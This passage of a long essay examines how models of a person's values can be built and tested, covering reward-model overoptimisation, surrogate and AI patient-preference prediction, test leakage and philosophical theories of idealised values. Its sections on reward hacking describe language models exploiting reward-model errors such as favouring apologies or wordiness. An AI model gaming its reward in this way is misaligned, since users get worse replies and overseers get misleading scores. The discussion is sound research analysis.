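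Testing cannot settle what the rheumatologist values either. The identifiability theorem showed that models with opposite accounts of what she wants can predict exactly the same behaviour. A builder with ten such models would never see them disagree about anything she does, so would have no reason to consult her. Unlike in the case of ten weeks of reflection, where nobody can answer the builder's question, the rheumatologist is available here, but no answer she gave would rule out any of the models.

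If the builder asks her what she cares about, her reply is evidence of her values only if the builder also assumes something about how she reports them, for example that she does so accurately when she is calm and has time to think. Without such an assumption, the reply is just more behaviour, and all ten models may predict it, including one in which she wants her patients to stay ill and says the opposite. The assumption would at least turn her values into something that resembles what the builder can test. Taylor thinks builders should aim for this, though being able to check the answers directly would still be better.

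### Average error and search

Even when the rheumatologist can check any answer, she has time to check only a sample. A sample is enough for many purposes. If a clinic uses the model to forecast how much of a drug it will need, for example, a few bad predictions hardly change the total. Bad predictions matter more when a program searches for the treatment plan the model scores highest.

Suppose the model badly overrates 1 plan in 1,000 and is right about all the others. She checks 500 plans chosen at random:

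chance of missing every error = 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The program then searches through 10,000 plans. About ten of them will be overrated, and it is almost certain to meet at least one:

chance of meeting no error = 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

A terrible plan can win if the model overrates it by enough. If sensible plans score up to 10 and the model scores a few terrible ones, 1 in every 1,000 plans, 20 points too high, a terrible plan will win. These errors add only 0.02 points to the model's average error (20 × 1/1,000), so the model would still look excellent in an ordinary held-out test.

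Checking more plans at random helps slowly. With about 3,000 checks, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. But she would need around 580,000 checks without a failure to be 95% confident that a search through 10,000 plans had less than a 5% chance of encountering an error. Checking the plan that the search selects takes much less work. She can do this if she can recognise a terrible plan when she sees it, but not if the plan is terrible for reasons that would take her ten weeks to find.

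In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) compare a reward model's expected error on data with regret, which is how far the behaviour produced by optimising the model falls short of the best possible behaviour. They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a model can achieve that error and still lead to behaviour with high regret.

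The numbers above show how both halves of this can be true. If a kind of plan makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, then:

largest possible error on that kind of plan = ε / p

If the average error is ε = 0.02 and one kind of plan makes up p = 1/1,000 of the test data, the error on that kind of plan can be as large as 20. Guaranteeing an error below 1 would require an average error below 0.001. Rarer plans would require a still lower average, and for a plan that never appears in the data, no average is low enough. A held-out score is therefore reassuring about a search only if we know how rare the riskiest options are in the test data.

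### What happens to real reward models

Developers of language models run into this regularly, because training a language model against a reward model is a search for replies that score high. In the best-known experiments, Gao and colleagues measured the damage by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. They trained other reward models on its judgements and then optimised replies against those models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the score from the trained model kept improving, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

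One simple way to optimise is to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the curve that describes the gold score in this case. In slightly simplified notation:

gold score = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K

K is proportional to the logarithm of n, and measures how far the selection moves the replies away from what the language model usually writes. The square-root term grows quickly at first, so a little searching helps, but the last term grows steadily and eventually outweighs it. The gain is largest when √K = d₁/(2d₂), and has fallen back to zero by the time K is four times as large.

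Suppose, as an invented example, that d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.25 and K is the natural logarithm of n. The gold score is then highest when choosing the best of about 55 replies. Choosing from 3,000 gives 83% of that highest gain, and choosing from 9 million is no better than taking the first reply. A developer who looked only at the trained model's score would see it keep rising as n increased.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern across training methods and model sizes. It appears even in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. With this method, the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

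The mistakes behind it can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Apologies may well have been common in the replies people preferred, but training against such a model favours them even when there is nothing to apologise for. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated replies that score well but that people dislike.

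Reward models also make many mistakes before anyone optimises against them. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on a public set of human comparisons. All scored below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four measured features, including the reply's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. Some of the remaining error is probably due to disagreement among the annotators. The improvement could also be misleading, since a search can make a reply longer without making it better.

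### What the remedies cost

The usual protection is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training with this penalty changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

A higher β means a stronger penalty. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses training from human feedback as a reweighting of this form and shows that it can amplify errors in the reward. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is bad, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all the others:

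| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of bad replies after training |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

A strong penalty limits the effect of the error, but it would hold back a reply that deserved the 10 points by the same amount. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often leave much of a model's potential unused. Fluri and colleagues prove that even with such penalties, low error can come with high regret.

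For a model of a person, keeping close to the data has a more basic drawback. The charity director has only ever chosen between programmes that help up to 20 people. A rule that keeps the model's recommendations close to her recorded choices would count against the programme for 1,000 people, whatever she thinks of it. The rule would protect her from a bad extrapolation by discouraging all extrapolation, but the builder made the model in order to extrapolate.

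Another remedy is to train several reward models, use their disagreement to estimate where they are unreliable, and lower the scores there. If five models score one plan at 9, 9, 8, 9 and 8 and another at 20, 18, 3, 2 and 4, the second has the higher average (9.4 against 8.6), but the disagreement is a good reason to choose the first. This works when the models make different mistakes. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to overrate apologies, and then their scores will agree despite the error. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier work that combining models makes them more robust but doesn't remove all the blind spots that a search could exploit, and *PIRA* adds that many of these methods are complicated and hard to apply in practice.

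### Patients who can't be asked

Doctors already have to act on predictions they can't check. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and has left no instructions, someone else has to decide about treatment. The usual standard is substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Most US states give this decision to a surrogate, normally a close relative.

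A systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), examined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The details here come from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The studies asked patients who could still answer which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as being in a coma on a ventilator months after a stroke. Their surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin, and neither did surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient.

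Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates were probably easier than the rest. In those scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so knowing the person doesn't seem to have made these surrogates more accurate overall.

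A later study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), shows how a high score can hide this. It presented hypothetical strokes to 200 patients and their surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates correctly predicted the patients' choices 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused it.

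The study also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, given how common each answer is. Kappa was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for a question about joining a trial. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) says surrogates do no better than chance. That seems too harsh as a summary of the 68% figure, but it is nearly true of some of these stroke decisions.

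In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose helping surrogates with a language model fine-tuned on data about the individual patient. They call it the P4 and think of it as a psychological digital twin. Critics of an earlier proposal to predict patients' wishes from demographic data had objected that it treats people as members of a group and ignores their own reasons.

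*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that if the data show what the patient wanted, nobody needs the model, and if they don't, the model will rely on patterns in the population. This seems a little too simple, because the evidence might be scattered over ten years of messages that no doctor could read in an emergency. But the results for digital twins support part of the objection, since twins did best when the record contained something close to the question.

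The first tests of such predictors are recent. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best model reached 70.6% accuracy.

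Using data from the same survey programme, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, found that 65.2% of older Swiss adults wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everybody would therefore have been right for about 65% of people. This baseline is rough because the samples aren't identical, but the models probably improved on it by only about five percentage points.

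Language models have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), GPT-4 was given 28 treatment choices by each of 50 synthetic patients and predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. Extra examples soon stopped helping. The patients were generated from the answers of real cancer survivors, so this was partly a test of one model against another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a real person's kidney-allocation choices and found little or no improvement in predicting the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82%, so the language models failed to use information that the choices contained. Fine-tuning, as Earp and colleagues suggest, might do better than putting examples in a prompt. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants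 and an early prototype, but gives no baseline.

All of these predictions concern people who could still answer. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues accept that predictions about real incapacitated patients may be impossible to validate to everyone's satisfaction. There may be no record of what the patient thought. A patient who dies can't say whether the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. They suggest first comparing surrogates and models on hypothetical cases, then studying people who are close to losing capacity. The second study would use only earlier data to predict what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and after any recovery. This would be a much better test than a survey of healthy adults, but it could include only patients who can be asked at some point.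 *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

Even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's stated preference would reproduce wishes based on factual mistakes. Only 9.3% of the people in Meier and colleagues' survey correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A doctor who followed the model might resuscitate someone who would have refused if they had known the odds.

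Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that avoids some of these difficulties. The model could draft an advance directive (written instructions for treatment) for the person to approve or correct while still competent. If the rheumatologist reviewed such a draft at 60, she would answer questions that nobody could ask her after a stroke at 75. Printing the odds of survival next to each question would also make her answers depend less on false beliefs. The directive would cover only situations that somebody had thought of, and her views might change before 75, though she could revise it every few years.

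### Tests the model has already seen

A held-out test depends on the builders having kept the answers out of training. This is hard to confirm for language models, because their enormous training text may include the test questions, the typical answers and articles discussing them, a problem researchers call leakage.

Suppose a model has seen 60 of 100 test questions in training. It gets 95% of those right and 65% of the new ones:

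0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% = 83%

Someone who relied on the 83% figure would badly overestimate how well the model does on questions it hasn't seen. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios.

Builders can avoid leakage by using a model with documented training data, or by testing only on material that appeared after the training data ends. The first option usually rules out the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, because their training data is usually undocumented. The second limits the material available for testing.

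Hullman and colleagues describe another approach, which can be used even if the model has memorised some of the test. Researchers first define a complete list of scenarios, for example by varying the number of players and the amount of money in an economic game. They draw scenarios from the list at random, use some to choose the best prompts and measure the model's accuracy on the others. If the model has memorised a third of the list, it will have memorised about a third of the sample too, so the measured accuracy reflects its accuracy on the whole list, but not on scenarios outside it.

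Leakage doesn't explain all of the models' success. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) reports that GPT-4's simulations correlated strongly with the results of real experiments, including some from after its training data ended. It also reports that simulated respondents fail tests of whether their answers change over time as people's do.

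For a model of one person, leakage depends on how public the person is. A language model's training data probably includes Daniel Dennett's later books, so asking it to predict them from his early ones would be a poor test. The data is unlikely to include the rheumatologist's answers to a private interview. But the model may still have learned how most doctors answer the same questions, and a builder could mistake that for knowledge about her.

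### What testing can still do

Many researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in place of people in a related one. This can go wrong even when the match looks good. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, covering 156 studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

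Another experiment they cite shows how small errors can add up. A language model's labels were 90% accurate, but a statistical analysis based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the errors are related to what the analysis is about, as when a model slightly overstates how much one political party's supporters give to charity and slightly understates it for the other's.

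The alternative is statistical calibration, which keeps asking some real people and uses their answers to correct the model. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its 10,000 older patients would want resuscitation. Digital twins of all 10,000 say that 70% would. The hospital then asks 200 patients chosen at random. Of these, 62% say yes, while their twins had said 69%, so the twins were 7 points too high:

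corrected estimate = 70% + (62% − 69%) = 63%

The correction removes the twins' bias on average, however large it is. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on how good the twins are. Asking 200 patients and ignoring the twins gives a standard error (a measure of typical sampling error) of about 3.4 points. If the twins match 85% of individual answers, the combined method brings this down to 2.7. If they match 73%, as Park and colleagues' best twins did on survey questions, it goes up to 3.7, and the hospital would have done better without them. (Statisticians can avoid the loss by giving poor twins less weight.)

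Calibration gives a reliable figure for the group but doesn't identify which patients the twins got wrong. It also requires real answers to the question of interest from a sample of the same people. For predictions about one person's future, builders need tests that involve time.

The simplest test beyond the training data is to hold out later periods. In an ordinary held-out test, the builder picks cases at random, so the model may train on the rheumatologist's decisions from May and July and predict the ones from June. If the builder instead trains it only on decisions up to the end of 2023 and tests it on those from 2024 and 2025, the test includes whatever has changed in her or her clinic since then. The accuracy for each later month also shows how quickly the model goes out of date.

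A builder can also test a similar extrapolation over a shorter period. If the data covers two weeks of reflection and the builder wants predictions for ten, the time increases fivefold. The builder could train a model on what people conclude within three days and test it on what they conclude after two weeks, which is a slightly smaller proportional increase. If the model fails, there is little reason to trust it at ten weeks. Passing would strengthen the case for trusting it but wouldn't be conclusive, because something might begin in the fifth week that never happens in the first two, such as boredom with the question.

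Past changes of mind let a builder test a model over longer periods without waiting. For example, the builder could use the trainee in general practice whose judgement drew closer to her trainer's over six months. The builder would fit a model to her first month, add a description of the training she was about to receive, and have it predict her judgements in the sixth month. The obvious baseline is to predict that she won't change, which is also the mistake language models tend to make. The test should include trainees who stayed the same, because a model that predicted change for everybody would look impressive if the builder tested it only on people who had changed.

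Some past changes span decades, so this kind of test can cover a much longer period than waiting can. But people change their minds because of illness, new jobs and their friends' opinions, as well as careful thought. A model that predicts such changes well may have learned how people drift rather than where careful reflection would take them. Builders could give more weight to cases in which the person later explained the new view and still endorsed it, although there will be fewer of those.

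A builder who increases the reflection time in steps can see how fast the errors grow and stop when they get too large. If the first test covers one day of reflection and the builder doubles the time after each test, it takes eight or nine tests to reach a year. Going from one year to a thousand takes another ten doublings, but the person will probably not live long enough to test more than six of them.

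## Is there a fact about what the person would judge?

Nobody can check a model's prediction of what the rheumatologist would conclude about end-of-life care after a thousand years. The prediction could still be right, if there is a fact about what she would conclude. But she has never formed a view on many of the questions people would put to such a model, and the view she would form may depend on accidents, such as which book she reads first. If it does, even a model that perfectly predicted one of her possible conclusions would not have found her judgement, because there would be no single judgement to find.

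### People are unreliable in strange conditions too

Machine-learning systems often fail on cases unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, since they also developed in a narrow range of circumstances. Dai suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations, and often judge badly outside it.

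Suppose someone playing a computer game finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? What if the player saves the game first but never means to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in many other copies of the game? Most people have no settled reaction to these questions. Keeping the game running could also be wrong, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

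A perfectly faithful model would have the same weakness, because a wrong but extremely persuasive argument that would convince the rheumatologist would also convince an emulation of her. A program that searches for whatever she would like most could also exploit errors in her values, much as training against a reward model exploits errors in its scores.

Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, which should warn them when their quick reactions no longer apply, and that such reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai suggests that people have already exploited this in Nazism and cults. It is also unclear which to trust when they conflict. One commenter trusted instinct more, since a grand theory of society might imply that a whole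 class of people should be killed, while people feel instinctively that this is wrong.

Someone else asked how a person's values could be mistaken at all. A program that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" is wrong because the photograph shows a cat, but if the rheumatologist's own values are the standard, there seems to be nothing that could make them wrong. Dai answered that outside the familiar region her reactions may be close to random, and that it doesn't seem right to treat a random reaction as what she really values. This is plausible, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to model her, because correctly predicting a nearly random reaction would reveal little about her values, and there might be nothing better to predict.

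Dai proposes keeping the person in familiar conditions. An idealised person would be an emulation in safe, supportive virtual surroundings, with other people for company and no outsiders to manipulate them. A powerful AI's final goal would refer to what a group of such people would conclude after reflection. Working this out would take too much computation at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people. If something later corrupted real people's values, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and compute the group's conclusions directly.

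One critic would often trust people living through a situation over people reasoning about it from a safe distance. Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. That addresses the objection about distance, but choosing which strange experiences to have also requires judging unfamiliar things. Familiar surroundings don't make a question familiar, either. The rheumatologist could think about the creatures in the game while sitting in an exact copy of her own kitchen and still have no idea what she owes them.

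### When concepts stop applying

People state their values using concepts such as "patient", "harm" and "consent", but these concepts can break down in new situations. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he gives the example of an AI that runs a company and has learned to maximise its share price. Without breaking any law, the AI starts making partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As it planned, the public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies. The teddies bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts brilliantly.

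The concepts of shareholder value and wrongness have both splintered here. Shareholder value used to go together with the share price, but the price is now zero and the shareholders may be better off. This is surprising but manageable, since someone can compare what the teddies are worth to their owners with what the owners lost. It is harder to judge whether making the teddies was wrong, because owning one is a little like keeping a pet and a little like having a servant, and the use of human tissue raises separate worries.

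Armstrong says he could reach either verdict after learning more. He describes values in such cases as under-defined but not undefined. A person's verdict may depend on which analogy they think of first, yet people rarely reach disastrous conclusions. Armstrong is more optimistic than Dai, though he accepts that people sometimes extend their values into active evil.

Stuart Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to cases where its old definition fails. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. But in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives temperature as a concept that can be extended in two ways, into the physicist's quantity, defined by energy and entropy, and into the neuroscientist's account of why a day feels hot.

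Armstrong and his colleagues have built a small test of this for AI systems. The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system is then given images in which the face and the word don't match. It should detect the mismatch and produce two candidate versions of its goal, one based on faces and one based on words, rather than pick one.

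The number of candidates depends on what data the system has been given. In a simpler task, every training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But each curve of each zero could also be used to classify the images, so there are hundreds of possible features. The useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits if the new images combine a zero with a one, but between the left and right halves if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

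The rheumatologist's idea of relief could split in the same way. In all her cases, patients who stopped minding their pain did so because it had eased. Suppose a new drug leaves the pain just as strong but stops patients from minding it. This is relief if what she values is that patients don't mind their pain, but not if she values the easing of the pain itself. Her record supports both readings equally, and she may not have a view until someone describes the drug to her.

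Someone still has to choose between the candidates, and Armstrong mentions several methods. Builders could ask people directly, or idealise people's answers in ways they would endorse. They could extend particular values first and then fit them to people's views about which values to have, or start with those views. He thinks only experiments will show which methods work, and he doubts there is a "true essence" of human value for any of them to reach. His favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That extension now looks natural, but the people who wrote the phrase did not intend it, so it is a poor guide to what they would have said if asked.

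### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have long argued about a similar idea. Full-information theories hold that what is good for someone is, roughly, what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) begins with cases where learning a single fact clearly improves a desire. A thirsty person stops wanting a drink on learning that it is poison, and someone stops wanting to see a man hanged on learning that he is the defence lawyer and not the accused. The theories extend this to everything a person might learn.

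Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's version. Railton asks what a person would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. The informed self's role as an adviser matters because the two selves have different needs. A rheumatologist who knew everything would not need a medical textbook, but she would want her ordinary self to read one.

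Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defends a related theory on which there is a definite fact about such verdicts. It compares this fact to the number of apples on a table. People can miscount the apples and later correct themselves, and a pill that makes someone see an extra apple doesn't add one to the table. On this theory, what is right for a person is the result of applying a fixed process of extrapolation to the mind they have now. A pill that made the rheumatologist want to kill people would change what she wants, but not the result of extrapolating her present mind. On this view, a model can be right or wrong about a verdict she has never formed, just as a guess about the number of apples can be right or wrong before anyone counts them.

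The comparison works only if there is one process to apply. Everyone agrees on how to count apples, but the extrapolation has to include arguments that might change her mind and exclude ones that would only manipulate her. Arbital separates the two using conditions that people would endorse. She would therefore have to decide, with her present mind, which changes count as improvements.

### Could anyone compare all those lives?

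Full information about a choice between careers, for example, would include what each life is like from the inside. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives that includes the points of view we would have while living them. She argues that no single person could have this view. The rheumatologist might have become a nun, a soldier or a gambler, and each life would have given her different traits and different ideas about what matters. She could not know both the nun's life and the gambler's from the inside at once, because the first requires the nun's faith and the second requires lacking it.

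David Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994. Some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who grows up in an Amish community, with little idea of how outsiders live, has experiences that nobody who has already lived in many other ways could have. An adviser who tried the lives one after another would also be changed by each one, so the order might affect her verdict. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't obvious why anyone should trust the judgement of a person who has just remembered thousands of lives at once.

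Sobel also thought that the limits these theories remove help explain how we value things at all (quoted in Murphy 1999). A person with one life and forty working years has to commit to something. It is hard to say how much of the rheumatologist's devotion to her patients would remain if she had unlimited time and had also lived everyone else's life.

The objection is weaker for small extrapolations. A person can decide whether an arthritis drug is worth its side effects without having lived a very different life. The objection is strongest against proposals that give a modelled person centuries and every available experience, because the model would have to predict how those experiences combine, and no real person has ever had them all.

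### Why the ideal verdict should count

Even if someone could build the fully informed adviser, she might be so different from the actual person that they wouldn't care about her recommendations. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that Rosati's objection here starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with their current motives and ignore their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motives, so the theories can take them into account. This reply helps someone who has clear ideals, but not someone who wants to be both a devoted doctor and a less driven person and hasn't decided which matters more.

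The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise at all. It makes sense to ask the time of someone with an accurate watch because there is a correct time and the watch tracks it. But most people who define value by ideal verdicts reject this comparison. *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's paper, says they think the response constitutes the fact rather than tracking it. If there is nothing for the rheumatologist's verdict to track, it is unclear why a calm verdict should count for more than an angry one.

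The poisoned drink example suggests part of an answer. The person wanted to quench their thirst, and the information corrected a mistake about how to do it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about idealised values, accepts this but thinks the hard cases are different. People have conflicting desires, for reasons they half endorse, and complete knowledge of the world wouldn't settle which desires to give up.

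Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who knows everything and wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This version can't explain the appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would prefer a field of happy puppies. Has the giant mind seen something precious, or has it gone wrong? A more everyday case is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without false statements or bad logic. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it insight afterwards.

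To settle such cases, someone has to choose a procedure for idealising. Carlsmith considers three ways to do so and finds problems with each:

- Choose it without consulting the person. "Full information" is the best candidate, but it leaves open how to weigh conflicting intuitions and in what order to have experiences.
- Let the person choose it now. They may be torn about procedures as well as about values, or may favour one that would lock in their mistakes.
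- Let their idealised self choose it. This goes round in a circle, because someone first has to decide how to idealise that self. It also excludes too little, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" depends partly on what people want now, so it has the same difficulty with people who wish for incompatible things.

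### Convergence, ranges and advice

Perhaps all sensible procedures lead to similar conclusions, so the choice between them hardly matters. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but not guaranteed. Some people argue that it is rational to bet on convergence. They say that someone who sticks to their present views misses the answer if reflection converges, and loses nothing by following any procedure if it doesn't. A commenter replied that only people with no firm convictions have nothing to lose. If the charity director is sure that suffering matters most, and an arbitrary reflection procedure would change her mind, she stands to lose something she cares about now.

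Another reply is to accept a range of answers. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference, and similarly, a theory of what is good for someone needn't rank every pair of lives. A range can still exclude a great deal. Carlsmith, for example, expects that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things. This reply seems the most useful for a model of a person, because it doesn't require a single answer and still lets the model rule some answers out.

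Carlsmith would treat idealised selves as advisers, without letting their verdicts define what he should value. He can listen to a wiser version of himself, trust it less as it becomes harder to understand, and decide what to do about its advice. This makes Enoch's question much less pressing, because the rheumatologist has ordinary reasons to listen to someone who shares her concerns and knows more, just as she has reasons to listen to an experienced colleague. But this reply assumes that she hears the advice and decides whether to follow it, which she can't do if an AI treats her extrapolated verdict as an instruction and acts on it without asking her.

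### Answers that change when people are asked again

People's answers can vary even without a thousand years of reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than looking them up. The charity director probably has no stored preference about the gamble on helping 1,000 people, so when someone asks, she has to form one from her concern for how many people are helped, her dislike of failure and whatever else comes to mind.

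Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much such answers vary. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, and in each case people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. On average, people gave their own less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so roughly 34–38% of the time, so the rate on the hardest cases was more than half the rate expected from coin tosses.

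An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions and found that their answers to controversial cases changed 10–18% of the time. Indifference between the two patients could explain some of these changes.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain why people changed their answers. In the larger study, they did so more often when the considerations were evenly balanced, when they used more of the patients' features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and these models agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew.

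Some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired and taking a short cut, in which case the earlier answers may be better. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were least stable than for the 147 most stable. In most comparisons, the models' errors also became more frequent over time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed.

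The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and a transplant surgeon might answer more consistently. But most questions people want to extrapolate to are less familiar than choosing between two patients, so there is little reason to expect more consistent answers to those questions.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Suppose a model of the charity director gives a 50% chance that she would take the gamble. The figure could mean that the model lacks information about her, that she is undecided, or that she would reach different answers depending on which of several equally faithful ways she used to think it through.

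A builder with several candidate models can separate the first two possibilities. Let p be the probability that one model gives for her saying yes. Then, across all the models:

total uncertainty = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If five models are certain she would say yes and five are certain she would say no, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. The models disagree about her, and asking her would show which are wrong. If all ten say 50%, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0. They agree that she could go either way, and more data of the same kind won't change that if they are right. (The second term is also 0 if all ten share the same mistake.)

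An undecided person may be indifferent or torn, and a small improvement to one option can help show which. Suppose the director can't choose between a programme that saves ten lives and one that teaches 400 children to read. If she thinks them exactly equal, she should prefer the first programme once it saves an eleventh life. If she still can't choose, she has no fixed rate for trading lives against literacy, and a model that gives each programme a single score misrepresents her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to alternatives, such as keeping a separate score for each value or giving a range instead of a single number.

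The third possibility appears only when the builder varies the conditions of reflection. Suppose every model predicts that she would accept the gamble after a year of studying statistics and refuse it after a year of visiting failed projects, and she has no settled view about which year would prepare her better. A model can be right or wrong about what she would say after each year, but there is no further fact about which answer is really hers. A model that weights the two years equally would give a 50% chance that she would accept, but giving the statistics year 80% of the weight would raise that to 80%, even though nothing about her had changed.

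Each situation calls for a different report:

| Situation | Evidence for it | What the model should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model may be wrong | Candidate models disagree, or her real answers contradict them | The range of predictions, and the question that would best narrow it |
| She is undecided | The models agree that she would waver, and her answers vary when someone asks again | That she is undecided, how often she would give each answer, and what pulls her each way |
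| Several answers are equally faithful | The models agree about each set of conditions, but the conditions lead to different answers and she favours none of them | Each answer with its conditions, and whatever they have in common |

An undecided person may make up her mind next week, and several answers may seem equally faithful to her only because the record is incomplete. If someone described both years to the director, she might say that visiting only failed projects would give her a distorted picture. The builder should therefore look for her views on good and bad ways to reach a decision before concluding that she has none.

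A good report on the rheumatologist's views about end-of-life care might combine all three. It could state that she would oppose keeping a patient alive against their clear wishes under every set of conditions the builder tried, and that she wavers about patients who have left no instructions. It could add that the models give different predictions of how she would treat patients who change their minds as their dementia advances, because nothing in her record deals with them. On whether a family's suffering should count, it could give both the answer she would reach if she reflected among her patients and the different one she would reach among philosophers.

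## How much of the answer do the builders decide?

A conclusion that holds under every set of conditions the builder tried still depends on which conditions the builder thought to try. The builder has also already chosen which records to collect, which parts of the person to model, how to account for the person's mistakes and how to tell whether the model fits.

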